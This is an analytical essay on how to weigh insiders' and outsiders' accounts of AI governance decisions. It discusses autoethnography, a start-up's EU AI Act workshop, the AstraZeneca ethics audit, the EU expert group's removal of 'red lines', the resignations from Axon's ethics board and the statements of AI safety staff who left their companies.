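Jerolmack and Khan's point is strongest for claims about procedure. An employee asked how the company approves a model may describe the official process, or the process when it went well, and sincerely believe that this answers the question. An interviewer can reduce the problem by asking about the last launch instead of launches in general, and by asking to see the emails. Interviews are more useful for learning what people believed, feared or thought a rule meant, which an observer can only guess from their behaviour.

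### Whether one's own story is enough

Autoethnographers disagree about whether their work has to lead to general conclusions. Leon Anderson, in *Analytic Autoethnography* (2006), argued that it should. He wanted researchers to be full members of the group they study, to reflect on their own influence and to appear openly in the text. He also wanted them to talk to other members and to use the experience to improve a theory that applies beyond the group.

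Carolyn Ellis and Arthur Bochner, in *Analyzing Analytic Autoethnography* (2006), objected that this would turn the genre back into conventional ethnography. They wanted stories that let readers feel what an experience was like and respond to it, and they thought a detached analysis would lose that. Sara Delamont rejected both versions in *Arguments Against Auto-Ethnography* (2007). She thought that social scientists have a duty to collect data about other people, and that those who write about themselves cannot get enough distance from what is familiar to them. She also doubted that such work can be ethical, since a named author's colleagues and relatives are easy to identify. She accepted reflexive writing about fieldwork, provided the research was about someone other than the author.

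Anderson's requirement to talk to other members is the most valuable part of this debate for a reader who wants to know how an organisation makes decisions, because other members can contradict the author. A story in Ellis and Bochner's sense can be good evidence of what it was like to be on a safety team that lost an argument, but it is poor evidence of why the team lost, which the author may have had no way of knowing.

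A project in AI governance shows how little autoethnography can yield without outsiders' accounts. In *Developing a Permanent Symposium on AI*, Mackenzie, Paul and colleagues (2025) use the method to document their own plan for a global online forum about AI. They keep reflective journals, store notes and original documents on a shared drive, and intend to code them. Their main insight so far is that the participants want to use their professional resources to build the forum and believe they can. This finding shows the founders' optimism but doesn't establish whether the forum is feasible. Their published chronology lists the project's steps in order but dates hardly any of them, so a reader could not easily compare it with anyone else's records. The study is still in progress, and the stored files may eventually support further findings.

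### A governance officer studies his own work

Insider action research has produced a more informative case. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) describe an attempt to bring the European Union's AI Act to the developers of a start-up that makes AI products for industrial training. Jarvers was both the company's AI governance officer, responsible for its compliance, and a researcher at the Technical University of Munich. The company had about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products fell into the Act's high-risk categories, which carry the strictest duties, but its leadership wanted to prepare in case later ones did.

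Jarvers first extracted 14 requirements from the legal text, on topics such as logging, human oversight and technical documentation. He met the company's chief technology officer twice to adapt them, get approval and decide who would take part. In November 2025 he ran a 90-minute workshop, the most time the leadership would pay for. Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner attended. Working in three groups, they wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and proposed ways to meet it. The whole group then discussed each proposal until they agreed where to place it on a chart of impact against effort.

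The participants completed one survey in the days before the workshop and another before they left. In the second, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources. Four wanted developers and the governance officer to decide together how to meet new requirements and to do the work together, while two wanted them to share only the work. Nobody wanted developers merely to be kept informed.

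Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how the developers saw the requirements:

- **Convergence:** the law asked for something the developers already wanted. The Act requires certain systems to log events automatically, and the team was planning a logging tool anyway to trace errors that customers reported.
- **Existing practice:** the company already did what the law asked. It told users that they were talking to an AI system, for instance, and had only to document this.
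- **Disconnection:** the developers saw paperwork with little benefit to the product. They put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the corner of the chart for high effort and low impact, under the label "Money Pit".

Some requirements fitted both of the first two patterns. According to the article, the developers judged requirements by who benefited. They valued those that helped users or themselves and saw little value in those that mainly helped auditors.

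Jarvers followed up three requirements over the next eight weeks. Two developers installed the logging tool in about 32 working hours. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed them only one more day because a customer's deadline was close. The tool still did not identify individual users, which the Act requires for certain high-risk systems. Checking and documenting the notices to users took about two hours and led to no change in the product. For the technical documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system with them, which took about eight hours. The developers rated the documentation's value beyond compliance as negligible.

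Outsiders rarely learn these details of hours, deadlines and gaps. But the three cases do not test the three patterns, because Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos chose them to illustrate different relationships between compliance and the developers' priorities.

Their claim that the workshop changed attitudes has weaker support. Participants rated the same eight statements before and after it, but the article gives no scores from the first survey, so the seven out of eight could be a rise, a fall or no change. The evidence of a shift is comments made afterwards, such as one participant's remark that they now saw governance "less like a necessary evil". That remark depends partly on remembering an earlier attitude, and Fischhoff and Beyth's students did not reliably remember even predictions they had written down. The second survey also asked for an example of a legal requirement that aligned with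 product quality, but not for one that conflicted with it.

### What the safeguards could catch

Jarvers had a stake in the result because he had designed and led the workshop, and its success would make his job look more worthwhile. He and Papakyriakopoulos took several precautions, each of which could catch only some biases.

An outside researcher helped to run the workshop and took her own notes. Her template covered who spoke and who stayed quiet, whether people deferred to leaders or technical experts, and whether Jarvers's job might be influencing the outcome. She could have caught him steering the discussion or later remembering it too favourably, but not bias in the choice of requirements or participants, which he had settled with the chief technology officer beforehand. She would also have struggled to tell whether a developer was persuaded or just being polite to a colleague. She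 was independent of the company, but less independent of the study because she had advised on its design.

Papakyriakopoulos, who had no tie to the company, met Jarvers every week. According to their article, he raised questions that Jarvers had not considered and challenged claims that overstated the workshop's effects. Such meetings are a good check on reasoning, and they may have contributed to the article's frank list of limitations. They are a weaker check on facts, because a supervisor who knows a company mainly through one employee can notice an overstated conclusion but not an awkward conversation that the employee left out.

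In his position statement, Jarvers says that he cannot fully separate his interpretation from his investment in the workshop and his professional stake in governance work, so readers can allow for this. That is far more useful than a list of academic backgrounds, because it shows which result he had reason to want. But the statement does not itself catch any bias, and authors can disclose only the biases they know about.

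None of these measures deals with the participants' own reasons to be agreeable. They knew that refusing to contribute data would not affect their employment, and Jarvers promised not to pass individual answers to the employer. But both surveys asked for their names, and the colleague whose work they were judging would read the answers. An outside researcher could have collected anonymous answers, although with eight people, participants might still have been identifiable. The company reviewed the manuscript only for confidential information, which limits direct censorship, but an employee might still choose his words carefully.

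The most credible findings are those that did not suit Jarvers. A governance officer has little reason to invent developers who consider his documentation worthless, or to report falsely that nearly all of them still saw governance as competing for their time. The comments about a change of heart are weaker evidence, since he might well have collected and quoted such comments even if the change had been shallow or brief. The authors also warn that a start-up with existing certifications and a willing leadership may not resemble other companies.

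### Studies by outsiders

Outside researchers avoid some of these problems but face others. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of how it applied its ethical principles for AI. They joined weekly meetings online, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once. They could observe employees both preparing among themselves and answering the auditors' questions.

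This let them compare what people said in different settings. In one audit meeting, an employee had to explain what data a supplier had used to train a system. The employee admitted to not knowing, and to having tried and failed to get the data. The company's principles called for robust, inclusive datasets, but neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the data behind systems from outside suppliers. Mökander and Floridi also found that, during the audit, people in some parts of the company still didn't know about the document setting out its principles. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 working hours. It did not test any AI models, which surprised some of the staff.

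Neither researcher had a career at AstraZeneca to protect, but the company funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship that the University of Oxford administered. Both researchers acknowledge that such arrangements can create pressure for positive results. They also signed a non-disclosure agreement with the auditing firm, which they do not name. To put people at ease, they took notes instead of recording the interviews, so nobody can check their quotations against a tape. Their observations of AstraZeneca seem solid, and several are unflattering to the company. However, a study of one company cannot support their claim that its efforts are "highly representative" of many large firms with similar principles.

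Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) chose breadth over depth in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewing 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. Eight said their organisation had a board or committee that reviews algorithms. Five of these boards could approve or stop a project, while three, including the only one at a technology company, had no power to decide. Thirteen of the 17 mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit.

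To protect the interviewees, the researchers did not record employers' names, paraphrased every quotation, and destroyed the recordings when the project ended. This confidentiality affects the likelihood ratio in two ways. It makes true statements more probable, because interviewees probably found it easier to criticise their organisations. But it also removes most of the penalty for false statements, because no colleague can come forward to correct an account and no later historian can check the interviews against records of the events, as Neisser checked Dean's testimony against the White House tapes.

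Only one interviewee described each of the eight boards, and Hadley and colleagues deliberately chose technical staff over leaders, who they acknowledge may not see all of an organisation's governance. An engineer can reliably say that a board reviewed her model, but if she says that it reviews every model, she may be repeating the policy. The study's conclusion that review boards are among the more effective approaches is weaker still. Nearly all the interviewees struggled to say what success would look like, so the study is better evidence that such boards exist in several forms than that they work.

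Wu thinks audits like AstraZeneca's start too late. Auditors who interview staff and read documents after a system exists may never learn which alternatives the developers considered, or why they dropped them. He proposes ethnographic audit trails, in which a social scientist or ethicist works inside an AI laboratory and keeps a chronological record of its decisions and their circumstances. Software already logs changes to code, but it does not record that a developer made a change because of a remark by the director.

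Wu's own fieldwork, from October to December 2023, suggests what such a record would contain. The foundation's laboratory was building a system to summarise diplomatic conferences. A linguist told the developers to divide conversations into questions and answers, a debater told them to look for arguments and supporting facts, and the system came to define a summary in those terms. The laboratory's manager worried that its chatbot might confuse a politician's personal opinion with a country's official position. The manager treated this as a performance problem, while Wu considers it an ethical one. It is useful here that Wu separates his observations from his reflections, because a reader can accept that the manager had this worry without accepting Wu's broader view that every technical design decision is also an ethical one.

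Wu was a paid intern at the foundation during his research, and he changed what he was studying by drawing flowcharts of how panel discussions usually go and writing a script that instructed the system to extract information based on them. He discloses this, but he could not publish most of the code and other technical material. This kind of audit trail would be valuable evidence in a dispute about whether a launch came before its test results, if the company did not control who could read it. Wu says nobody has yet tested the method in AI development, and he expects access to be a major obstacle.

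### Fieldwork at the leading AI companies

Published fieldwork from inside a leading AI developer's safety team or a government AI institute is hard to find, and may not exist. The closest work looks at neighbouring settings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks that relied heavily on trust and reputation, and a risk that members would come to think alike. Many people on safety teams may belong to this community, but researchers cannot learn from its public forums how a company weighs a safety team's warning against a launch date. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite fieldwork by Ruster and Davis with three AI start-ups, which is closer to a company's daily work but is not a study of a frontier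 safety team.

Secrecy and competition explain much of the gap. Outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies, but mainly to assess risks rather than to document how colleagues reach decisions. A researcher who did get in would struggle to keep people anonymous, because a safety team may be so small that everyone in the company could recognise the one person who objected to a particular launch. The researcher would then have to leave out the objection, describe it too vaguely to be useful as evidence, or ask that person to accept the consequences of being identified.

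## Members of advisory bodies on what happened in their meetings

Researchers have published little from inside AI companies' safety teams, but experts who sit on official groups and company ethics boards quite often describe their meetings in public. Most have another job, so they can criticise the result without losing their income. They took part in the arguments they describe and usually favoured one side.

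Readers have an unusual chance to compare insider accounts of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, because several participants described the same nine months of drafting, and both an early draft and the final text are public. The Commission set up the group in June 2018 with 52 members from companies, universities, consumer organisations, trade unions and public bodies. The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and then policy recommendations for governments. The group published draft guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and released the final text on 8 April 2019.

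Under the voluntary guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They set out four ethical principles and seven requirements, such as transparency and human oversight, and include a list of questions organisations can use to check their own systems. Members argued over whether the guidelines should also name uses of AI that are never acceptable.

### Four accounts of the same drafting

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was the harshest critic. He gave his account to Klöver and Fanta for *No red lines*, an article published shortly after the final text. He said that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification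 by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pushed to remove the term from the whole document.

Metzinger called this sort of process "ethics washing", meaning that companies join ethical debates to postpone or prevent legislation. In a newspaper commentary, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He was not proud of the compromise, but thought it was the best document in the world on the subject.

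Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry members, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby association Digitaleurope, had tried to play down the risks of AI. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that "red lines" were removed from the text. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, published a longer analysis that August, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It describes how members from very different professions gradually learned to understand one another. Even "bias" means different things to computer scientists and ethicists. The group met nine times and adopted the guidelines by consensus. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did.

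Gry Hasselbalch, a co-founder of the think tank DataEthics.eu, was also positive. In *A human centric approach to AI*, written on the day of the launch, she called the negotiation "actually a success". She wrote that companies and civil society had clashed over how to balance risks and opportunities, but that the result struck a balance between them. She treated "red lines/critical concerns" as a single topic and noted that the guidelines now described these concerns in very general terms.

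The two favourable accounts contradict the two critical ones less than their tone suggests. Hasselbalch compared the guidelines with twenty years of technology development in which, as she saw it, nobody had put people at the centre, while Metzinger compared them with the text he and Bergmann had wanted. They judged the same document by different standards, so a reader with a full record of the meetings could still agree with either.

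### What the drafts establish

The drafts confirm part of Metzinger's story but show that the timing was different from what it suggests. Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the group's workshops, reported in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that an earlier leaked draft contained a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft the group published in December 2018, the section had become "Critical concerns raised by AI".

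The heading therefore changed before the public consultation opened, so neither the 500 comments nor the January meeting at which national governments gave their views can have caused the change. Someone who compared only the two published versions would miss the change and might conclude that Metzinger had invented it.

Most of the content of the red lines survived under the new heading. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) discusses five areas: identification without consent, covert AI systems, citizen scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and longer-term concerns. The first four closely match the examples Metzinger gave to Klöver and Fanta. But the draft mostly sets conditions for these uses, which the leaked version had ruled out. It acknowledges that scoring already happens in schools and driver licensing, and calls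 for transparency and ideally a way to opt out. It supports the European Parliament's call for a common position on autonomous weapons, but adds that such weapons might reduce collateral damage.

The draft is also the best record of the dispute from the time. A note at the top of the section says that the section had "sparked lively discussions" and that members "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raise concerns. A second note calls the part on longer-term risks highly controversial. The group wrote these notes three months before it finished, when nobody knew which side would be happier with the result, so the disagreement that Metzinger and Pachl later described cannot be a product of hindsight. The notes do not identify who disagreed.

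In the final guidelines, the critical concerns moved from the chapter on ethical principles to a section of examples near the end, next to a list of AI's benefits. The passage on scoring changed only a little. The draft referred to mass scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights". The final text, as quoted by Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, refers to "citizen scoring in violation of fundamental rights" and repeats the request for transparency and a way to challenge unfair scores.

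Metzinger's complaint that the final text no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles goes further than the text justifies. The word "non-negotiable" is absent, as Klöver and Fanta found, but Smuha quotes a passage saying that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". Another passage says that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the AI system "should not proceed in that form". Both passages state non-negotiable principles, although neither names a use of AI that would violate them. Metzinger's objection to the group's removal of specific prohibitions was reasonable, but he stated it too broadly.

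The final guidelines kept a short passage on "potential longer-term concerns", which recommends assessing them regularly, although Klöver and Fanta also report that a section on long-term risks disappeared completely except for a footnote. The examples, such as artificial consciousness and superintelligence, went into the footnote, along with a remark that many members considered them unrealistic. The cut was still substantial, because the December draft had explained over several sentences and long notes why a very unlikely but very harmful development might deserve attention.

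The critics did not tell Klöver and Fanta about another deletion. The draft had five ethical principles, and the final text has four because it omits beneficence, the duty to do good, which came first in the draft. Smuha lists beneficence among the most controversial points the group discussed. A reader who relied only on Metzinger and Pachl would not know about this argument, because people interviewed about a negotiation tend to talk about the points they cared about and lost.

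### Who removed the red lines

Pachl's statement about Bonefeld-Dahl describes what Bonefeld-Dahl argued for and what happened to the text, and claims that one caused the other. As a member of the same group, Pachl was in a good position to know what Bonefeld-Dahl argued for, and the leaked draft confirms the change to the text. It is much harder to know what caused the change. In a group of 52 that seeks consensus, a phrase can disappear because one member objects strongly, because a dozen object mildly, or because the chair wants to stop discussing it.

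Metzinger's account supports Pachl's claim that industry members wanted the term removed, though in what Klöver and Fanta report he blames "numerous" representatives and does not single out Bonefeld-Dahl. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Metzinger and Pachl attended the same meetings, were both unhappy with the outcome, and spoke to the same reporters. They could easily have discussed who was to blame before either gave an interview. But Hasselbalch, who liked the result, also describes a clash between industry and civil society, and she probably did not make up a conflict that complicated her own verdict.

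Bonefeld-Dahl's refusal to comment is almost no help in establishing whether she removed the phrase. A lobbyist who had removed it might prefer not to discuss it, but a lobbyist who had not might also see no benefit in a public quarrel with a colleague. Pachl had some reason to be careful, because the two were jointly responsible for drafting part of the policy recommendations and a false accusation would have made that harder. Pachl also had a reason to speak, since publicity might help her in negotiating that draft.

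The group's membership makes industry influence plausible but does not prove it. Klöver and Fanta count four experts in ethics and 23 members from companies, or 26 if lobby associations are included, which is half of the group. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, gives the group's final composition as 50 experts: 23 from industry, 17 from academia and ten from civil society and public bodies. By then, some members had left and the Commission had replaced them from a reserve list. The figures also depend on whether lobby associations count as industry.

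Smuha argues that no interest group could impose its views, because the guidelines needed consensus and not just a majority. This is only partly true, because a consensus rule makes it hard for any camp to force a sentence into a document but easy to keep one out. Members who wanted red lines needed nearly everyone to agree, so their opponents could block them by continuing to object. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but 26 of the 52 members could still have blocked the red lines by voting against them, since the other 26 would not have been a majority.

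That calculation assumes that members voted with their side, but Smuha reports that they often did not on the most controversial points. Her examples are beneficence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The critics' account supports her on AGI. According to Klöver and Fanta, the members who threatened to leave if the long-term risks stayed in were Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both academics. Bergmann, who helped draw up the red lines, came from a company. It is therefore too simple to say that industry removed everything Metzinger wanted.

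It may still be true of the red lines. Smuha says only that the camps "often" did not matter, and her article never mentions the red lines, so her remark does not refute Pachl. Her general description of the group is probably accurate, but it cannot replace evidence about the deletion.

Her account is strongest on procedure. As coordinator she knew the rules, the timetable and the number of meetings, and anyone can check most of what she says about them. She had some interest in presenting the process as a success, since she had helped to run it. But she also reports that members strongly criticised the deadline, and that the group could not test its list of questions before publication, as it had planned to do. These admissions make her more credible, but she can be wrong even about dates. Her list of the meetings held before the group adopted the guidelines puts one in October 2019, clearly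 a slip for 2018.

Smuha presents the absence of dissenting opinions as a sign of consensus, and formally it was, but the first page of the guidelines carries a notice that members did not necessarily agree with every statement. Metzinger signed the guidelines and harshly criticized them in public within days. He may have thought a flawed document was better than none, which fits his remark that neither the United States nor China had anything comparable. Outsiders know his objections only from what he said after he had lost. A written dissent would have left a dated record of them and perhaps prompted a reply from those he blamed.

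Another member, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, gave his view earlier in the process, when the group had met only three times. In EUobserver's *Dual EU 'expert groups' on AI risk duplication*, he called his experience "mixed", praising the other members' expertise but saying that the group's size made things complicated. He could not yet have been defending or attacking the final text, so his account is better evidence of the working conditions than a similar complaint would have been in April, but it doesn't show what each member wanted.

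The mathematician Olle Häggström worked with Metzinger on passages towards the end of the drafting. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) writes that their efforts failed, and that he shares Metzinger's disappointment and his view of industry's tactics. He knows first-hand that these passages were written and that they did not appear. His agreement about who was responsible should count for much less, because he was not a member of the group.

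No transcripts of the meetings are public. A working copy of the text with each member's edits would show who proposed replacing "red lines", and perhaps when. It might not show who would have refused to sign if the phrase had stayed, which may matter more in a negotiation by consensus.

### Ethics washing and the law that followed

The charge of ethics washing is a claim about motive, and Metzinger extends it from this group to companies and governments in general. His membership gives him little advantage in judging motives. He could observe what industry members said and which edits they supported, but they are unlikely to have told 51 colleagues that they wanted to delay legislation. Much of his commentary isn't testimony, such as his philosophical argument that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. Readers can judge that argument without knowing anything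 about the meetings.

The most concrete evidence for delay comes from Klöver and Fanta, who report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethical guidelines would not be ready in time. They add that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But this does not show that Digitaleurope caused the delay. The Commission had set the deadlines, and members from all sides complained about them. The delay also seems to have been short. In December the group expected to deliver its policy recommendations in May 2019, and it published them on 26 June.

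Those recommendations fit poorly with the claim that industry used the group to prevent regulation. According to Smuha, the group asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability, audits and prior oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The same members who could not agree on red lines in the guidelines endorsed these recommendations less than three months later. Industry members may have accepted them because a recommendation to consider a rule would do them little harm, or they may have objected to prohibitions in an ethics document and not to regulation as such. Either explanation fits what is known about their behaviour in the meetings.

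The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. They cover some but not all of what Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out.

| Area | December 2018 draft of the guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Proportionate use, on the assumption that people have not consented | Bans police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases |
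| Covert AI systems | People should know, or be able to find out, that they are dealing with a machine | Generally requires disclosure, but does not ban such systems as a class |
| Citizen scoring | Transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a common legal position | Does not apply to systems used only for military purposes |
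| Longer-term concerns | Further consideration and research | Requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks |

The law disproves the strongest version of Metzinger's fear, that ethical guidelines would replace binding rules. The guidelines may still have delayed those rules, but it is impossible to tell without knowing when the Commission would have proposed a law if it had not first asked for guidelines. The law also doesn't show what anyone in the group intended, since people can try to prevent a law and fail.

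Later research suggests that experts, as well as companies, can use ethical guidelines to their own advantage. Gamerdinger and Willers (2025), in *Solving AI ethics?*, used interviews and internal documents to study how experts turned the EU's general principles into guidance for the insurance sector. They found that one professional group, whose members could claim expertise in both technology and ethics, strengthened its position in the industry by taking on the task of "solving" AI ethics. They call this "instrumentalization from below". The finding is a useful correction to the idea of ethics washing, which focuses on firms that want less regulation and draws attention away from experts who gain work and status from the process. Researchers who combine interviews with documents can also detect such motives more easily than a single member can, because they can compare what people say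 with what they did.

### The vote on Axon's Taser drone

Members of a company's ethics board can usually say more about whether the company took their advice than about official rules. Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In a report published in 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon said it would not sell such a product for the time being.

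In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board considered a limited trial of police using a Taser-equipped drone in situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 to recommend against the trial. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. Nine board members resigned within days. They said in a public statement that the announced use was very different from the one they had reviewed, and that Axon had gone ahead even though they had urged it to hold back.

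Accounts of the affair differ on the size of the board, but twelve people voted, so it had at least twelve members at that point. A larger figure could be right only if someone was absent or abstained, or if it included people without a vote. If the board had exactly twelve members, the resignations left three.

Eight members had voted against the trial, but nine resigned. Unless the membership changed in the intervening weeks, at least one of those who resigned had not voted against it. This supports the members' explanation that they resigned over the announcement, and makes it harder to dismiss them as the people who had opposed the drone from the start.

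A recorded vote is much better evidence than a member's impression that "most of us were against it". The company and the members who stayed could have contradicted the count. The vote establishes that a clear majority opposed even the narrow version, and that Axon knew this when it made its announcement. But the board had voted on a different plan from the school drones, so the vote doesn't show that Axon overruled the board on them. The members who resigned were careful to make this distinction in their statement, but some retellings omit it.

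Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, replied that the drone was an idea and not a product, and that the company was pausing the project in response to feedback. He regretted that some members had left before the company could address their technical questions. The two sides agree about the vote and the announcement but disagree about what the company owed the board. Smith treated the announcement as the start of a discussion, while the members thought the discussion had already happened and Axon had ignored its result. Former members later published a report on their deliberations. The report gives their reasoning for the vote as they understood it, but by then they had fallen out with the company and knew the outcome.

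The affair is poor evidence about whether the board had mattered before 2022. A company may listen to advice on most matters and disregard it on the one its chief executive cares about most, so the fact that Axon ignored the board on an urgent decision does not show that the board never had any influence. The 2019 decision on face recognition does not prove that the board was effective either. The technology was then unreliable on body cameras, and cities had begun to ban its use by police, so Axon would have had commercial reasons to hold back even without a board.

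The pause in June 2022 raises the same problem. Nobody can tell from the sequence of events whether Axon would have paused without the resignations, though the nine could naturally think they had caused it because the two came at around the same time. Civil liberties groups, journalists and many others had also criticised the drones by then. The resignations probably added to the pressure, since they made it difficult for Axon to say that independent experts had approved its approach.

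### How to show that advice made a difference

Members of advisory bodies often claim influence that is not recorded in any vote or resignation. They say that a phrase in a law came from them, or that a meeting would have gone differently without them. Such claims are about what would have happened otherwise, which members did not witness any more than outsiders did. A member can observe that she made a proposal and that an official later adopted it, but she has to infer that the official would not have adopted it without her.

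Pachl's claim about Bonefeld-Dahl has this form too, although it assigns blame rather than credit. Even if Bonefeld-Dahl had been absent all autumn, someone else would quite possibly have had "red lines" removed, since the December draft describes broad disagreement and Metzinger mentions numerous industry members who opposed the term. Pachl could still be right about what Bonefeld-Dahl did, but it may not have been decisive.

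When a law matches an adviser's proposal, the match is better evidence of the adviser's influence if the proposal was distinctive than if it was popular. The likelihood ratio shows why, using invented figures. Suppose an adviser tells an official that a new law should require transparency, and the law does. The chance of this is perhaps 80% if the adviser was influential, but still 70% if the official ignored him, because dozens of other people asked for the same thing. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.1, so the match is almost no evidence of influence. If he had instead proposed an unusual rule that had only a 5% chance of appearing without him, and the law included it, the ratio would be 0.8 / 0.05 = 16.

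Readers can test Smuha's claims about the expert group's effect on other organisations in this way. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles that largely agree with the guidelines, and 42 countries signed up to them. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, because by 2019 many governments and organisations had drawn up lists that included fairness and transparency. The OECD's use of the term "trustworthy AI" is stronger evidence, because the expert group had made it the centre of its framework.

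Smuha adds that several members of the expert group also sat on the OECD's, as did the Commission itself. This overlap makes it more likely that ideas passed from one group to the other, but it weakens her conclusion that the spread of those ideas confirms the soundness of the framework. If some of the same people helped write both documents, the agreement between them is not fully independent support. Even if the OECD borrowed a term, that does not prove the term changed what its principles require.

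It is even harder to trace the AI Act's bans to the group. The Act bans some social scoring, which the members had discussed, but Metzinger described citizen scoring as already happening in China, so European politicians could have known about it without the group. The Act's rules on biometric identification followed years of campaigning and negotiation by many people. Better evidence would be a Commission document from the time that cited the group's advice as the reason for a change, ideally with an earlier draft from before the change. A statement by the official who made the change would also help, though officials may give others too much credit when doing so does them no harm.

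Members may overestimate their influence without meaning to deceive anyone. Each remembers making her proposal, working on it and seeing the text change, but she has not seen the other emails the drafter received that week. If ten advisers made the same suggestion, all ten can sincerely believe that theirs changed the text. This can happen even when people are in the room for the other suggestions. Robert Kennedy remembered a suggestion about answering Khrushchev as his own, although three officials had made it before him in the same meeting.

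Members' stakes in the work, and when they give their accounts, also matter. The European Commission's *Gry Hasselbalch*, a short biography, says that she later led international outreach for the EU's initiative on human-centred AI. This is no reason to doubt her sincerity on launch day, when she may not have known about any such job. But if she claimed today that the guidelines had changed policy around the world, she would be assessing work that she had since been employed to promote. Critics can have a similar stake, because the worse the guidelines are, the more important their attempts to stop them seem.

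These claims are easier to check when more drafts are published. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 before the final version appeared in July 2025. Independent chairs wrote it with comments from close to a thousand participants. If a participant says that her group secured a new safeguard, or that companies had one removed, an outsider can look for the change by comparing the dated texts. If the passage had already changed before the meeting in which she says she won the argument, her account is wrong. If it changed afterwards, she may be right, but the change may also be due to the many other participants who had asked for the same thing.

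## Safety staff who leave and colleagues who stay silent

Unlike the chairs of the EU's code of practice, AI companies do not publish the drafts and messages behind their decisions, and employees who leave must usually keep them confidential. Some instead release a statement explaining why they left. Six researchers did so prominently in 2026, four from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. These departures are usually compared to Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

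| Author | Post | Statement | What the job probably let them see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment at OpenAI | Posts on X, May 2024 | What his team asked for and what it got |
| Mrinank Sharma | Leader of Anthropic's safeguards research team | Letter, February 2026 | Research on safeguards and their introduction |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist at OpenAI | Newspaper essay, February 2026 | Which research questions the company pursued |
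| Jacob Coxon | Researcher at Anthropic, previously at OpenAI | Posts on X, September 2026 | How the companies train models, and how colleagues talk |
| Joe Benton | Member of Anthropic's safety team | Blog post, September 2026 | Safety research, and colleagues' worries |
| David Robinson | Leader of the writing of OpenAI's safety reports | Magazine essay, October 2026 | Test results and the run-up to launches |
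| Shaya Zarkesh | Leader of a research infrastructure team at Anthropic | Open letter, November 2026 | Researchers' tools, and internal talk about strategy |

Coxon and Zarkesh did not hold safety posts. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. A Fortune headline gave him three years at Anthropic, but the article beneath it, Huamani's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), gives three years as his total at the two companies. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had spent only four months at Anthropic. Four months is enough time to learn how colleagues talk about risk, but hardly enough to see how the company usually handles a launch.

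### What the statements reveal about decisions

Robinson was the best placed of the seven to say whether a launch like the imaginary one was approved before the test results arrived. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Anyone who writes such a report needs to know which results have arrived and when the company plans to release the model.

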